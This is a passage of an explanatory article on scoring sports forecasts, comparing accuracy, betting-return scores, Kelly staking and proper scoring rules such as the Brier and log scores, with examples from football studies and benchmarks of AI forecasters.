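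B also made three poor-looking picks. All six favourites won, so B must have picked a draw or an outsider in three of those matches. These picks lower B's accuracy a lot, because the favourites were far more likely to win. In the return, they count the same as any other losing bets.

The example shows that the two scores measure different things, but ten matches are too few to show that B is the better forecaster. If one of B's three correct calls in the balanced matches had been wrong, B's return would have been −2%. With a 5% margin, odds of 2.80 imply a chance of about 34%, so someone who picked a team at random in each of four such matches would get at least three right about 12% of the time. A's success is about as likely to be luck, since six favourites at 1.40 all win about 10% of the time.

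### Zimmermann's bets on American sports

Zimmermann (2017), in *Wages of wins*, found the same reversal with real results, though in American sports. The study calculated what several statistical models for predicting winners would have earned from a $100 bet on every game in the 2015/16 season.

Unlike football matches, games in these sports can't end in a draw for betting purposes, so a forecaster who doesn't pick the favourite has picked the underdog. Bookmakers in the United States quote the odds as money lines. In one of Zimmermann's examples, a bettor had to stake $300 to win $100 on the Atlanta Hawks (decimal odds of 1.33), while a $100 stake on the Detroit Pistons would win $240 (3.40). When bookmakers consider a game even, known as a pick 'em, a $100 bet on either team wins about $91, so a bettor has to be right 52.4% of the time to break even.

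The clearest case is the college basketball tournament, with 67 games.

| Model | Accuracy | Favourites right | Upsets right | Even games right (of 5) | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified version of Ken Pomeroy's ratings | 70.1% | 43 | 0 | 4 | −$231 |
| Naive Bayes | 68.7% | 39 | 5 | 2 | +$294 |
| Neural network | 64.2% | 38 | 2 | 3 | −$606 |

The Pomeroy model picked 47 games correctly and Naive Bayes picked 46, a difference of 1.5 percentage points in accuracy. Yet the Pomeroy model lost $231 while Naive Bayes won $294. Zimmermann attributes the gap to the five upsets.

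The Pomeroy model lost money by picking underdogs that lost, rather than simply by backing favourites, as the table could suggest. Favourites won 46 of the 62 games that had one, and backing all of them would have made $30. The Pomeroy model got 43 of these 46 games right and picked the underdog in the other three. It picked no winning underdogs to make up for those losses. Naive Bayes picked 12 underdogs, and five of them won.

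With so few games, the profit depends on a handful of results. A winning bet on an underdog pays at least about as much as the stake, so if two of the five upsets had gone the other way, Naive Bayes would have lost money too. Its winnings also varied a lot during the tournament, and at one point were twice the final figure.

The professional American football season is a somewhat larger sample, with about 240 regular-season games. A neural network picked 142 winners correctly and a simple rating system picked 143. The rating system correctly picked 111 favourites to the neural network's 98, but the neural network correctly picked 29 upsets to the rating system's 18. Betting on the neural network's picks made a good profit, while betting on the rating system's picks made a clear loss.

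Betting on every favourite picked most of the winners in both NBA basketball and professional American football, but it lost money in both. In the NBA, favourites won 71.2% of the games that had a favourite, and betting $100 on each would have lost $2,374 over the season. In American football, favourites won 64.4%, and the same bets would have lost $1,216. None of Zimmermann's models made a profit on the NBA season.

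Zimmermann concludes that a model with modest accuracy can be attractive for betting if it does well on even games and upsets, and wants to train models for profit instead of accuracy. But a model may not keep calling upsets. *Learning predictive models for match outcomes in US sports* (2024) describes a test with real money, in which Zimmermann followed the Naive Bayes model and bet €100 on most games. In the 2016/17 American football season, the profit reached about €2,000 after 60 games, when the model was right 68.3% of the time and had called 17 upsets. Zimmermann kept betting until the end of October, but the model called only two more upsets and the profit fell to about €850.

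The NBA bets lost all of that in nine days. All the models also lost heavily at the start of the 2017/18 American football season, including a €600 loss in the first week. Zimmermann blames these losses mainly on chance, which may also explain the 17 upsets.

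## How does a return-weighted score work?

To calculate a return-weighted score from the odds, someone has to choose which result to bet on, how much to stake and which bookmaker's price to use. Each choice can turn a profit into a loss for the same forecast.

Suppose the fair odds for a match are 1.80 on the home team, 3.80 on the draw and 5.50 on the away team, and a forecaster gives these results probabilities of 52%, 26% and 22%.

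| Result | Fair odds | Implied probability | Forecast probability | Forecast probability × odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home win | 1.80 | 55.5% | 52% | 0.94 |
| Draw | 3.80 | 26.3% | 26% | 0.99 |
| Away win | 5.50 | 18.2% | 22% | 1.21 |

The last column shows the expected return on a stake of 1 if the forecast probabilities are correct. A forecaster judged on accuracy would pick the home win, but the away win has the highest expected return, at 1.21, even though the forecaster expects that bet to lose 78% of the time.

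### Crediting each correct pick with its odds

The simplest return-weighted score keeps the single pick that accuracy uses. A correct pick earns its decimal odds instead of one point, and a wrong pick earns nothing:

odds-weighted score = sum of the odds of the correct picks ÷ number of matches

A return-weighted score is the total payback divided by the total stake for a bettor who stakes 1 on every pick and gets back the odds of each correct one. It equals 1 plus the flat-stake return, so the two forecasters in the ten-match example, with returns of 12% and 26%, score 1.12 and 1.26.

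The score also equals accuracy multiplied by the average odds of the correct picks. The first of those forecasters was right 70% of the time at average odds of 1.60, and the second was right 60% of the time at 2.10.

A correct pick has to be credited with the full payback, including the stake. If it were credited only with the profit, which is the odds minus 1, and a wrong pick got zero, the score would leave out the stakes lost on wrong picks. At fair odds, picking a result with probability q would then earn q × (1/q − 1) = 1 − q on average. In the example match that is 0.45 for the home win and 0.82 for the away win, so anyone could raise their score by picking the outsider every time.

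With the full payback, the best pick is the result with the highest forecast probability times odds, so a forecaster who knows the score is odds-weighted should pick the away team here. A scorer who receives only the three probabilities usually takes the most likely result, the home win. By the forecaster's own probabilities, that bet loses 6% on average. The same problem arises when someone applies odds afterwards to picks from an accuracy contest, because the contestants had no reason to consider the odds.

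### Betting only where the forecast beats the price

A scorer can avoid such bets by using the probabilities to decide where to bet. The value-bet score, which follows a rule that Wheatcroft also used, stakes 1 on every value bet (forecast probability times odds above 1) and nothing elsewhere:

value-bet return = net profit ÷ number of bets placed

In the example match, only the away win qualifies. The table shows the profit on a stake of 1 under both rules.

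| Actual result | Bet on the most likely result (home) | Value bet (away) |
|---|---|---|
| Home win | +0.80 | −1.00 |
| Draw | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Away win | −1.00 | +4.50 |

The two scores agree only if the match is drawn. If the home team wins, the forecast succeeds under the odds-weighted score and fails under the value-bet score. Neither score is wrong, because the home win is evidence that the forecaster was right to call it the most likely result, and weak evidence against the claim that the away team had a better chance than its odds implied.

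At fair odds, every match has a value bet unless the forecast is identical to the implied probabilities. Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so a forecaster who is below the market on one result must be above it on another. When the two differ, a match has no value bet only if the bookmaker's margin is larger than the disagreement.

The value-bet score encourages a forecaster to look for prices that are too low or too high, but it doesn't account for the size of the gap between the forecast and the price. At odds of 5.50, a forecaster who gives the away team a 19% chance makes the same bet as one who gives it 60%.

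Stakes can vary from bet to bet. Clegg, Song and Cartlidge (2026), in *A market-initialised accelerated failure time model for in-play football forecasting*, simulated bets during 280 Premier League matches at the prices on Betfair Exchange, where bettors bet against each other. They sized the same bets in two ways. The first was fixed payouts, where the stake shrinks as the odds rise so that every winning bet pays back the same amount. A payback of 1 requires a stake of 0.56 at odds of 1.80 and 0.18 at 5.50. The second was Kelly staking, where the stake depends on the gap between forecast and price.

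One of their models estimated the teams' strengths from past results alone. Its 36,969 bets made a 1.0% profit with fixed payouts and a 1.9% loss with Kelly stakes, after a 2% commission on winnings. Either figure could be due to luck, but the difference can't come from the forecasts, because both simulations used the same bets.

### Letting the forecaster choose the stake

In the own-stake score, the forecaster decides both what to bet on and how much to bet. Ding and colleagues asked their four AI models for a pick and a stake of up to $100 of virtual money on each match. The score is:

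own-stake return = total net profit ÷ total amount staked

Suppose the forecaster in the example match puts $10 on the away team and $90 on a favourite at odds of 1.40 in another match. The favourite wins and the away team loses. The profit is $36 − $10 = $26 on $100 staked, a return of 26%. A flat stake of $1 on each bet would have lost $0.60 on $2 staked, a return of −30%. The forecaster's greater confidence in the favourite raises the own-stake score but doesn't affect accuracy or the flat-stake return.

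A forecaster can also maximize the expected own-stake return by staking everything on the one bet that looks best, because the expected return is the average of the separate bets' expected returns, weighted by stake. A forecaster who places a single $1 bet at odds of 5.50 and wins has a return of 450%. A cap of $100 per match doesn't prevent this, because there is no minimum. Reports of an own-stake return therefore need to include the number of bets and the total staked.

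*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) avoids the loophole by measuring how much the forecaster's money grows instead of the return on the amount staked. AI models started with a sum of money, the bankroll, and bet throughout the 2023–24 Premier League season. The season's score is the logarithm of the ratio of the final bankroll to the starting bankroll.

A tiny bet at long odds barely changes the bankroll, so it barely changes this score. The logarithm also penalizes large losses heavily. Losing half the bankroll lowers the score by 0.69, and the bettor has to double what is left to recover. A forecaster who stakes everything on one match and loses has a score of minus infinity. Under the own-stake return, a large losing bet subtracts only its share of the total staked.

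### Prophet Arena's Average Return

Prophet Arena, the University of Chicago benchmark, takes only probabilities from the AI models and calculates the bets from them. It uses prices from Kalshi, a prediction market where people buy Yes or No contracts on an event. A contract pays $1 if it is correct, so buying a Yes contract at $0.20 is equivalent to betting at decimal odds of 5.

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) defines the Average Return as the average payback from betting $1 on each Yes/No question. If p is the forecast probability of Yes, the dollar goes on Yes when p ÷ (price of Yes) is at least (1 − p) ÷ (price of No), and on No otherwise. A correct bet pays back 1 ÷ (price of the chosen side), and a wrong one pays nothing. A score of 1 means breaking even.

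A football match is three such questions. At the fair odds of the example match, the bets are:

| Question | Forecast probability of Yes | Price of Yes | Bet | Payback if right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the home team win? | 52% | $0.556 | No | $2.25 |
| Will it be a draw? | 26% | $0.263 | No | $1.36 |
| Will the away team win? | 22% | $0.182 | Yes | $5.50 |

If the away team wins, all three bets pay, and the average return is 3.04 per dollar. After a draw, only the bet against the home team pays, and the average is 0.75. After a home win, the average is 0.45. The bet against the draw costs a full dollar even though the forecast and the price differ by only 0.3 percentage points, because this score, like the value-bet score, depends only on the direction of the difference.

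Li (2025), in *How We Score & Rank LLMs in Prediction Markets*, describes a version that treats a set of mutually exclusive results as one event. It bets the whole dollar on the result with the highest ratio of forecast probability to price. In the example, this is the away win, which pays $5.50 or nothing. Both versions favour the away team, but the version with three questions always pays out something, so its scores fluctuate less.

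Putting the whole dollar on one result maximises expected profit for someone who doesn't mind risk. Yang and colleagues derive this rule as one end of a scale, with a number γ (gamma) for how much the bettor dislikes risk. At γ = 0, the bettor puts everything on the best ratio. At γ = 1, the bettor splits the dollar in proportion to the forecast probabilities, which is a form of Kelly betting. The same optimisation for the three results of the example match gives these paybacks per dollar:

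| Actual result | γ = 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home win | 0 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Draw | 0 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Away win | 5.50 | 1.45 | 1.21 |

Every column uses the same forecast and odds. The score ranges from 1.21 to 5.50 after an away win, and from 0.94 down to 0 after a home win. Prophet Arena uses γ = 0 by default, which lets a single match change the average the most.

### Opening odds, closing odds and the best price

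All these scores depend on betting odds, which can change before kickoff. If news of an injury to a home player cuts the away team's odds from 5.50 to 4.50, the 22% forecast makes the away win a value bet at the opening odds (0.22 × 5.50 = 1.21) but not at the closing odds (0.22 × 4.50 = 0.99).

The fairest odds to use are those available when the forecast was made. Closing odds put a forecast from the day before the match at a disadvantage because they include later news. Opening odds can give the forecaster an unfair advantage. Ding and colleagues collected forecasts about 24 hours before kickoff but settled the knockout bets at opening odds, which bookmakers had published earlier, so a model that found fresh team news on the web could bet at a price that no longer existed. Some of the profit in such a test may come from news that came out after the bookmaker set the odds.

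Grady and colleagues showed the AI models the closing odds and settled the bets at those odds, so each forecast could take into account the price of the bet. For older matches, closing odds may be the only ones available. Kaunitz and colleagues found closing odds online for hundreds of thousands of matches, but no source that recorded how the odds had moved before each match.

Price changes during a match also cause a problem, because the market reacts to goals within minutes. Yang and colleagues leave out forecasts made less than three hours before an event is decided, when the main advantage is fast access to news.

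The score also depends on which bookmaker's odds are used. Suppose one bookmaker offers 1.75, 3.60 and 5.20 on the three results, and another offers 1.70, 3.75 and 5.10. Their margins are 4.2% and 5.1%. A bettor who takes the better price on each result gets 1.75, 3.75 and 5.20, with a margin of only 3.0%. A forecaster scored at the best price therefore has an advantage over one scored at a single bookmaker's odds, and the advantage is larger with dozens of bookmakers.

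The best price in a database may not have been available to a real bettor, at least not for a large stake. Clegg and colleagues used the last traded price in their simulation, and they give this problem as one reason to treat their profit as preliminary. A single wrong price can also distort the return on a match, though it doesn't affect accuracy. Ding and colleagues, for example, had to correct one set of odds whose implied margin was economically impossible.

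### The margin and matches without a bet

The bookmaker's margin in KellyBench was about 5.3%, which Grady and colleagues say makes the task considerably harder. They plan to switch to exchange odds.

If the margin is the same for every bet, it lowers all odds-weighted scores by the same factor, so the ranking of the forecasters stays the same. With a 5% margin, a score of 1.00 at fair odds becomes 0.95. For value bets, the margin also affects which bets a forecaster makes. In the example match, the away team is a value bet at fair odds for anyone who gives it more than an 18.2% chance. A 5% margin raises that threshold to 19.1%, and raises the home team's from 55.6% to 58.3%. A forecaster who gives the away team 19% therefore bets at fair odds but not at the bookmaker's odds.

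The scorer then has to decide how to count matches without a bet. The most common method is to leave them out and divide the profit by the amount staked. Ding and colleagues do this, and the number of matches their models bet on ranges from 55 (ChatGPT) to all 104 (Grok).

Another option is to count unused budget as money kept, so that every match has the same budget and a match without a bet has a profit of zero. This can reverse a ranking. ChatGPT made $118 on $1,471 staked and Gemini made $322 on $8,660, so ChatGPT ranks higher by profit per dollar staked, but Gemini ranks higher when unused budget is counted.

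| Model | Matches with a bet | Profit ÷ amount staked | Profit ÷ full budget of $10,400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 55 | 8.0% | 1.1% |
| Gemini | 103 | 3.7% | 3.1% |

ChatGPT had the better return per dollar bet, while Gemini made more money from its budget. Dividing by the amount staked better tests whether a forecaster chose good bets, but it rewards forecasters who rarely bet. Dividing by the full budget suits a comparison in which everyone should have an opinion on every match, though it penalises a forecaster for correctly seeing that no bet was worth making. Yang and colleagues use a related measure, the Sharpe ratio, which divides the average gain over keeping the money by how much the payback varies.

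Some benchmarks require bets. The Average Return includes a one-dollar bet on every question. KellyBench requires at least one bet per matchday so that models put effort into forecasting instead of abstaining, but a model can meet this requirement with a one-penny bet.

### Fixed points for harder questions

Many contests give more points for harder questions instead of using odds. Schröder and colleagues include such a score, based on the German prediction game Kicktipp. A forecaster gets 5 points for the exact score, 2 for the right goal difference, 1 for the right match result and 0 otherwise. GPT-5.5 led with 1.39 points per match to Gemini's 1.36, while Gemini had the best Brier score. The lead in points is far too small to be meaningful, but the example shows that the choice of score can change who comes first.

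Fixed points give more credit for harder questions but don't adjust for how hard each match is to predict. Correctly picking the winner earns one point whether that team was an outsider or a heavy favourite, so the best pick for the match result is usually still the favourite.

WorldCup Arena (August 2026) asked its six AI models seven questions about every match and gave each question a fixed weight.

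| Question | Points | Average accuracy of the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Handicap | 4 | 54.5% |
| Result at half-time and full-time | 3 | 32.7% |
| Match result | 2 | 63.9% |
| More or fewer than 2.5 goals | 2 | 56.9% |
| Will both teams score? | 2 | 55.0% |
| Exact score | 2 | 13.5% |
| Odd or even number of goals | 1 | 49.4% |

Wang and colleagues set these weights before the tournament and made them vary less than bookmakers' payouts, because success on some questions that look hard is mostly luck. The clearest case is the exact score, which the models got right 13.5% of the time. Fair odds at that rate are about 7.4, and with a weight of 7, a couple of lucky score predictions could have decided the contest.

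The handicap's weight of 4 is harder to justify on those grounds. Bookmakers set the head start so that both sides have a similar chance, and the models did only slightly better than a coin toss. Yet handicaps supplied 30% of the points the models earned from matches, compared with 18% for the match result. The argument for a high weight is that a forecaster can't do well on handicaps just by naming the stronger team, which makes them closer to a test against the odds. But over 104 matches, a high weight also gives luck a lot of influence.

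Counting points for questions about the whole tournament, Claude won with 897 points, ahead of Seed (853) and GPT-5.5 (845). To see how secure the lead was, Wang and colleagues used a bootstrap. They drew 104 matches at random from the 104 real ones, allowing repeats, added up the points again, and repeated this 10,000 times. Claude came first in 53.6% of the draws, GPT-5.5 in 20.6% and Seed in 11.6%. Claude is the most likely winner of a repeat tournament, but its chance of winning is only slightly better than even.

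They also added up the same predictions in five ways.

| Way of adding up | Winner | Claude's place |
|---|---|---|
| Match questions only | Claude | 1st |
| First half of the tournament | Claude | 1st |
| Second half of the tournament | Seed | 2nd |
| All questions, including the tournament questions | Claude | 1st |
| Each day rescaled so that its best model gets 100 | GPT-5.5 | 5th |

Claude fell to fifth in the daily version, so its lead came from a few days with many points. None of the five versions reweights the seven questions, but the published accuracies are detailed enough to do that. On match questions alone, Claude led GPT-5.5 by 786 points to 764. With one point for every correct answer, it leads 343 to 341. With the original weights but no handicap question, GPT-5.5 leads 544 to 542. Claude got six more handicaps right than GPT-5.5, and the 24 points from those account for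 its whole lead.

### How the knockout rounds decided AI World Cup 2026

A question can also dominate a points system without having a large weight. In *AI World Cup 2026*, Shianifar and Faiud (2026) asked ten AI assistants to forecast the whole tournament once, before it began. The assistants earned points for the 72 group matches, the final group tables and the knockout rounds.

In a group match, a forecast earned 3 points for the correct result, 2 more for naming the winning team, 1 more for the right goal difference and 5 more for the exact score. Picking the right winner therefore earned at least 5 points. A correctly forecast draw earned only 4 unless the score was exact, because there was no winning team to name. In betting, by contrast, a draw usually pays more than a win for the favourite.

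In the knockout rounds, an assistant earned points for each team it correctly predicted would reach a round, from 2 points for the round of 32 to 12 for the final. Correctly predicting the champion earned 20 more. An assistant that predicted Spain would win the tournament could therefore earn 52 points from that one team.

| Part of the forecast | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Group matches | 246 | 270 |
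| Group tables | 221 | 264 |
| Knockout rounds | 0 | 242 |

The knockout rounds offered only about a fifth of the available points (275 of roughly 1,340), but they decided the ranking because the assistants' scores differed so much there. Total points correlated almost perfectly with knockout points (0.986) and hardly at all with group-match points (0.055). Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest accuracy in the group matches, at 63.9%, but finished sixth. Perplexity Pro led before the knockout points were added and finished ninth. GPT-5.5 Thinking won, and was the only assistant to pick Spain as champion.

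Perplexity Pro and Grok both scored zero in the knockout rounds, probably because they left out part of their answer or gave it in a form that the scoring program couldn't read. A complete forecast can't score zero, because 32 of the 48 teams reached the round of 32, so any list of 32 teams contains at least 16 correct ones, worth 32 points. Shianifar and Faiud note that the test partly measures whether an assistant can follow a demanding output format, and in these two cases that may have affected the score more than the assistant's ability to predict football.

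Shianifar and Faiud suggest checking the ranking under other weights, such as equal weights for the group and knockout phases, or no bonus for the champion. Without the bonus, GPT-5.5 Thinking would still be first, with 724 points to 717 for GPT-5.5. Equal weights would give the knockout rounds even more influence, because their share of the available points would rise from a fifth to half. To reduce their influence, a scorer would have to divide each part of the score by how much the assistants vary on it. Shianifar and Faiud want these alternatives set before the next tournament, since anyone who chooses the weights afterwards can see which assistant benefits.

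## How do returns relate to scores for probabilities?

The scores in the previous section measure the winnings from bets based on a forecast. Other scores measure how close the forecast probabilities were to the results, without using bets or odds. Football researchers mostly use the Brier score, the log score and the ranked probability score, and lower is better for all three. The log score still has an exact link to betting, because its difference from the market's log score equals the rate at which a certain kind of bettor's money grows.

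### Three scores for one match

The example match from the previous section had fair odds of 1.80, 3.80 and 5.50, which imply chances of 55.5% for a home win, 26.3% for a draw and 18.2% for an away win. The forecaster gave 52%, 26% and 22%. Suppose the home team wins.

For the Brier score, we write the actual result as 1 for the home win and 0 for the draw and the away win. We then square the gap between each forecast probability and its 1 or 0, and add up the squares:

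Brier score = (0.52 − 1)² + 0.26² + 0.22² = 0.346

A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecaster who is certain of the wrong result scores 2.

The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual result, so here it is −ln 0.52 = 0.654. It does not depend on how the forecaster divided the other 48%.

The ranked probability score puts the results in the order home win, draw, away win and compares running totals. The forecast's running totals are 0.52 after the home win and 0.78 after the draw. The actual result's running totals are 1 and 1, because the home team won. The score is half the sum of the squared gaps:

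ranked probability score = ½ × [(0.52 − 1)² + (0.78 − 1)²] = 0.139

The next table has all three scores for each way the match could have ended.

| Actual result | Brier, forecaster | Brier, market | Log, forecaster | Log, market | Ranked, forecaster | Ranked, market |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home win | 0.346 | 0.300 | 0.654 | 0.589 | 0.139 | 0.116 |
| Draw | 0.866 | 0.884 | 1.347 | 1.336 | 0.159 | 0.171 |
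| Away win | 0.946 | 1.046 | 1.514 | 1.704 | 0.439 | 0.489 |

After a draw, the market has the better log score and the forecaster has the better Brier score. The log score depends only on the probability given to the draw, and the market's was slightly higher, at 26.3% against 26%. The Brier score also depends on how the remaining probability is split between the two teams. The forecaster split it more evenly, which makes the sum of squares smaller.

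Scores with the same name can differ in scale. *A Modified Glicko Model for Rating Soccer Clubs and National Teams Worldwide* (2026) reports all three scores, but it averages its log score over three yes/no questions (home win or not, draw or not, away win or not). This gives the forecaster 0.401 for the home win instead of 0.654. Other papers use base-2 logarithms, which make every log score 1.44 times as large as natural logarithms do.

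Averages over many matches fall in a narrow range. These are the scores from Pitcan's 2,660 Serie A matches:

| Forecaster | Ranked probability score | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betting market | 0.1905 | 0.962 | 0.572 |
| Structural model (team strengths from past goals) | 0.1972 | 0.986 | 0.586 |
| League averages for every match | 0.2318 | 1.085 | 0.657 |
| One third for every result | 0.2340 | 1.099 | 0.667 |

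### What a proper scoring rule rewards

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating their true belief, and strictly proper if every other statement gets a worse one. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition. The Brier, log and ranked probability scores are all strictly proper.

Suppose the forecaster believes the probabilities are 52%, 26% and 22%, but considers stating 45%, 15% and 40% instead. The table compares the expected scores of the two forecasts, calculated using the probabilities the forecaster believes.

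| Stated probabilities | Accuracy | Return on the value bet | Brier | Log | Ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 / 26 / 22 (true belief) | 0.52 | +21% | 0.614 | 1.023 | 0.211 |
| 45 / 15 / 40 | 0.52 | +21% | 0.663 | 1.110 | 0.229 |

Both statements have the same accuracy because they make the home win the most likely result, and the same flat-stake return because they make the away win the only value bet. All three probability scores are worse for the false statement, which nearly doubles the away team's chance.

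The return per bet can reward forecasters for reporting probabilities they don't believe. Suppose a forecaster expects to earn 21% on one value bet and 2% on another, an average of 11.5%. The forecaster can raise the expected return per bet to 21% by copying the market's probabilities for the second match, which removes that bet.

A proper score guarantees only that the true probabilities score best on average. When two forecasters are both somewhat wrong, as they always are in football, two proper scores can rank them in opposite orders.

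### Is a draw closer to a home win than an away win is?

The ranked probability score is the only one of the three that treats a draw as closer to a home win than an away win is. Constantinou and Fenton argued in *Solving the problem of inadequate scoring rules* (2012) that football forecasts need a score like this. If the home team leads by one goal, one away goal makes the match a draw and a second makes it an away win. They therefore argued that when the home team wins, a forecast should be penalised more for probability given to an away win than for probability given to a draw.

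They supported this with five invented matches, each with a result and two forecasts, one of which they considered clearly better. None of the scores used in earlier football studies, including the Brier and log scores, rated that forecast as better in the last two matches. The ranked probability score did so in all five.

In the fourth match, forecast A gave a home win 60%, a draw 30% and an away win 10%. Forecast B gave a home win 60%, a draw 10% and an away win 30%. The home team won. Both forecasts get the same Brier score and the same log score, but the ranked probability score is 0.085 for A and 0.125 for B. Constantinou and Fenton consider A better because its probabilities as a whole point more towards a home win.

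Wheatcroft disputes this in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches*, arguing that one result can't show which forecast was better because that depends on the match's true probabilities. If forecast B gave the true probabilities, it was the better forecast even though the home team won.

In the fifth match, A gave probabilities of 50% for a home win, 45% for a draw and 5% for an away win, while B gave 55%, 10% and 35%. The home team won. The ranked probability score favours A, which is harder to defend because B gave the actual result a higher probability. Constantinou and Fenton give the example of a gambler who bets that the home team will not lose. A put the probability of that at 95% and B at only 65%, so A would have been more useful to the gambler. Wheatcroft replies that someone who wants to bet on "home win or draw" should score the forecasts for that yes/no question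 separately. He adds that in such a match the ranked probability score would favour A even if the home team had been certain to win.

We can test both arguments on the fourth match by working out how far A leads B after each possible result.

| Actual result | A's lead on the log score | A's lead on the ranked probability score |
|---|---|---|
| Home win | 0 | 0.04 |
| Draw | 1.10 | 0.04 |
| Away win | −1.10 | −0.16 |

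Both forecasts gave the home win 60%, so a home win is no evidence for one over the other. A still scores 0.04 better than B on the ranked probability score when the home team wins. Its advantage is the same after a draw, even though A gave the draw three times the probability that B did.

The ranked probability score is proper, so over many matches it still favours the forecaster whose probabilities are true. Whether that is A or B, the lead averages 0.02 per match. But if B is right, the ranked probability score needs about 2.3 times as many matches as the log score to establish the lead with the same confidence, by the usual signal-to-noise calculation. If A is right, the two scores need the same number of matches.

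Wheatcroft found the same weakness in simulations. In the first, each result was drawn at random from one of the two forecasts in a pair. One forecaster always gave the forecast that the result was drawn from, and the other always gave the wrong one. Wheatcroft counted how often each score rated the first forecaster higher. For a close variant of the fourth match, the ranked probability score fell clearly behind the other two scores as the number of matches grew.

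The second simulation used odds from 39,343 real matches. Wheatcroft treated the probabilities implied by one match's odds as true and paired them with similar probabilities from another match. The log score identified the true set most often. When the two sets were very close, the Brier score also beat the ranked probability score. One set was exactly right in every simulation, so the results don't settle which score is best for comparing two imperfect forecasts. Wheatcroft leaves that question open.

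A survey, *Machine Learning for Soccer Match Result Prediction* (2024), describes the choice of score as still under debate and advises choosing one that fits the purpose of the forecast. If the purpose is to find out whose probabilities for the three results are most accurate, Wheatcroft's argument is stronger. The order of the results affects how bad an error feels, but a home win is very little evidence of whether a draw or an away win was the more likely alternative. The ranked probability score makes more sense for someone who loses less from a near miss.

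The log score also has a drawback, because a forecaster who gives 0% to a result that then happens gets an infinitely bad score, which no number of good forecasts can offset. In practice, the choice of score often matters less than the dispute suggests. For example, all three scores rank the four forecasters in Pitcan's table in the same order.

### How money grows with the log score

Suppose a bettor divides all their money among the three results in proportion to the forecast probabilities, at fair odds. If the result that happens has forecast probability p and implied probability q, the bettor has staked a share p of the money on it at odds of 1/q. The other two bets lose, so the money is multiplied by p/q.

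The logarithm of p/q is ln p − ln q, which is the market's log score minus the forecaster's, or the forecaster's lead over the market. In the example match, the money is multiplied by 0.94 after a home win, 0.99 after a draw and 1.21 after an away win. These are the paybacks in the γ = 1 column of the table for Prophet Arena's rule. Their logarithms are −0.07, −0.01 and +0.19, which match the gaps between the log scores in the first table of this section.

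The multipliers from successive matches are multiplied together, so their logarithms add up. The average logarithmic growth per match over a season therefore equals the forecaster's average lead on the log score. This holds for the actual results, whatever the true probabilities were.

The equality makes small differences in log score easier to interpret. The structural model's log score in Serie A was 0.024 worse than the market's. A bettor who had spread all their money across each match's outcomes in proportion to the model's probabilities, at fair odds, would have lost about 2.4% per match on average. After 100 matches at that rate, about 9% of the money would be left.

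John Kelly published the theory behind this way of betting in 1956. He found that at fair odds, money grows fastest in the long run when one bets in proportion to one's own probabilities, whatever those odds are (Beuoy, 2026, *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation*). The odds still determine how fast the money grows.

Beuoy uses this to compare forecasters by letting them bet against each other. In one example, Bob gives the home team an 80% chance in a basketball game and Alice gives it 50%. Each has $50. Their bets match at a price of 65%, the average of their probabilities weighted by their money. If neither changes their mind and the home team wins, Bob has $50 × 0.80/0.65 = $61.54 and Alice has the other $38.46.

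Bob's share of the money is now 61.5%. If Bob and Alice were equally likely to have the right model before the game, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the same figure for the probability that Bob's model is right. A forecaster's share of the money can therefore serve as the probability that their model is the right one of the two.

### Two distances from the truth

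The expected growth depends on the true probabilities, here written t. We can split it into two parts:

expected growth = D(t‖q) − D(t‖p)

D(t‖q) is the divergence of the market from the truth, the sum over the three results of t × ln(t/q). It is how much worse q scores on average than the true probabilities under the log score. It is zero if q is right and positive otherwise. D(t‖p) is the same quantity for the forecaster. The bettor's money grows if the forecaster is closer to the truth than the market, and shrinks if the market is closer.

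If the forecaster's probabilities in the example match are exactly right, D(t‖p) is zero and D(t‖q) is 0.0049. The money then grows by about 0.5% per match and takes around 140 such matches to double. If the market's probabilities are exactly right, the money shrinks by about 0.5% per match. A forecaster with better probabilities than the market gains little per match unless the difference is large.

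The bookmaker's margin then takes away far more than this. Bleuler, Lapidoth and Pfister (2019), in *Gambling and Rényi Divergence*, give the identity for a horse race with any odds, and it has a third term:

expected growth = D(t‖q) − D(t‖p) − ln(sum of the inverse odds)

The last term is zero at fair odds and ln 1.05, or 0.049, with a 5% margin. With that margin, the forecaster who would gain 0.5% per match at fair odds loses 4.4%. A bettor who stakes everything needs a lead of 0.049 on the log score to break even, which is about twice the gap between the market and the structural model in Serie A.

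Bleuler and colleagues also prove that staking everything is not the best choice when the odds are worse than fair. The bettor should keep some money back and bet only where the forecast is far enough above the price. The growth of the bettor's money then no longer equals the forecast's lead in log score over the market's implied probabilities. A forecaster can have a better log score than the market and still find no bet worth placing.

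### A Kelly stake

For a single bet, the Kelly stake is the share of one's money that gives the fastest expected growth. Clegg and colleagues used the standard formula in their betting simulation:

Kelly stake = (p × o − 1) ÷ (o − 1)

If a forecaster gives a team a 50% chance at odds of 2.20, the stake is (0.50 × 2.20 − 1) ÷ 1.20 = 0.083, or 8.3% of the money. A win multiplies the money by 1.100 and a loss multiplies it by 0.917. The expected growth is 0.5 × ln 1.100 + 0.5 × ln 0.917 = 0.004, about 0.4% per bet.

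A bet at odds of 2.20 has an average profit of zero if the chance of winning is 45.5%. A bettor who estimates the chance at 50% and stakes one-twelfth of the bankroll has an expected logarithmic growth of about 0.4%. If the true chance is 45.5%, the expected growth is 0.455 × ln 1.100 + 0.545 × ln 0.917, a loss of about 0.4%. Overestimating the chance by 4.5 percentage points therefore turns the expected gain into a loss of about the same size.

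The two multipliers are again ratios of probabilities, 50%/45.5% for a win and 50%/54.5% for a loss. The money the bettor keeps back acts as a bet that the team will not win. For a single bet, the link to the log score therefore still holds despite the bookmaker's margin, provided that the benchmark is the break-even rate 1/o and not the lower implied probability.

Bettors often stake less than the Kelly stake in case their probabilities are wrong. The table compares half, full and double Kelly stakes on this bet.

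| Stake | Growth if the true chance is 50% | Growth if the true chance is 45.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Half Kelly (4.2% of the money) | +0.31% | −0.10% |
| Full Kelly (8.3%) | +0.41% | −0.41% |
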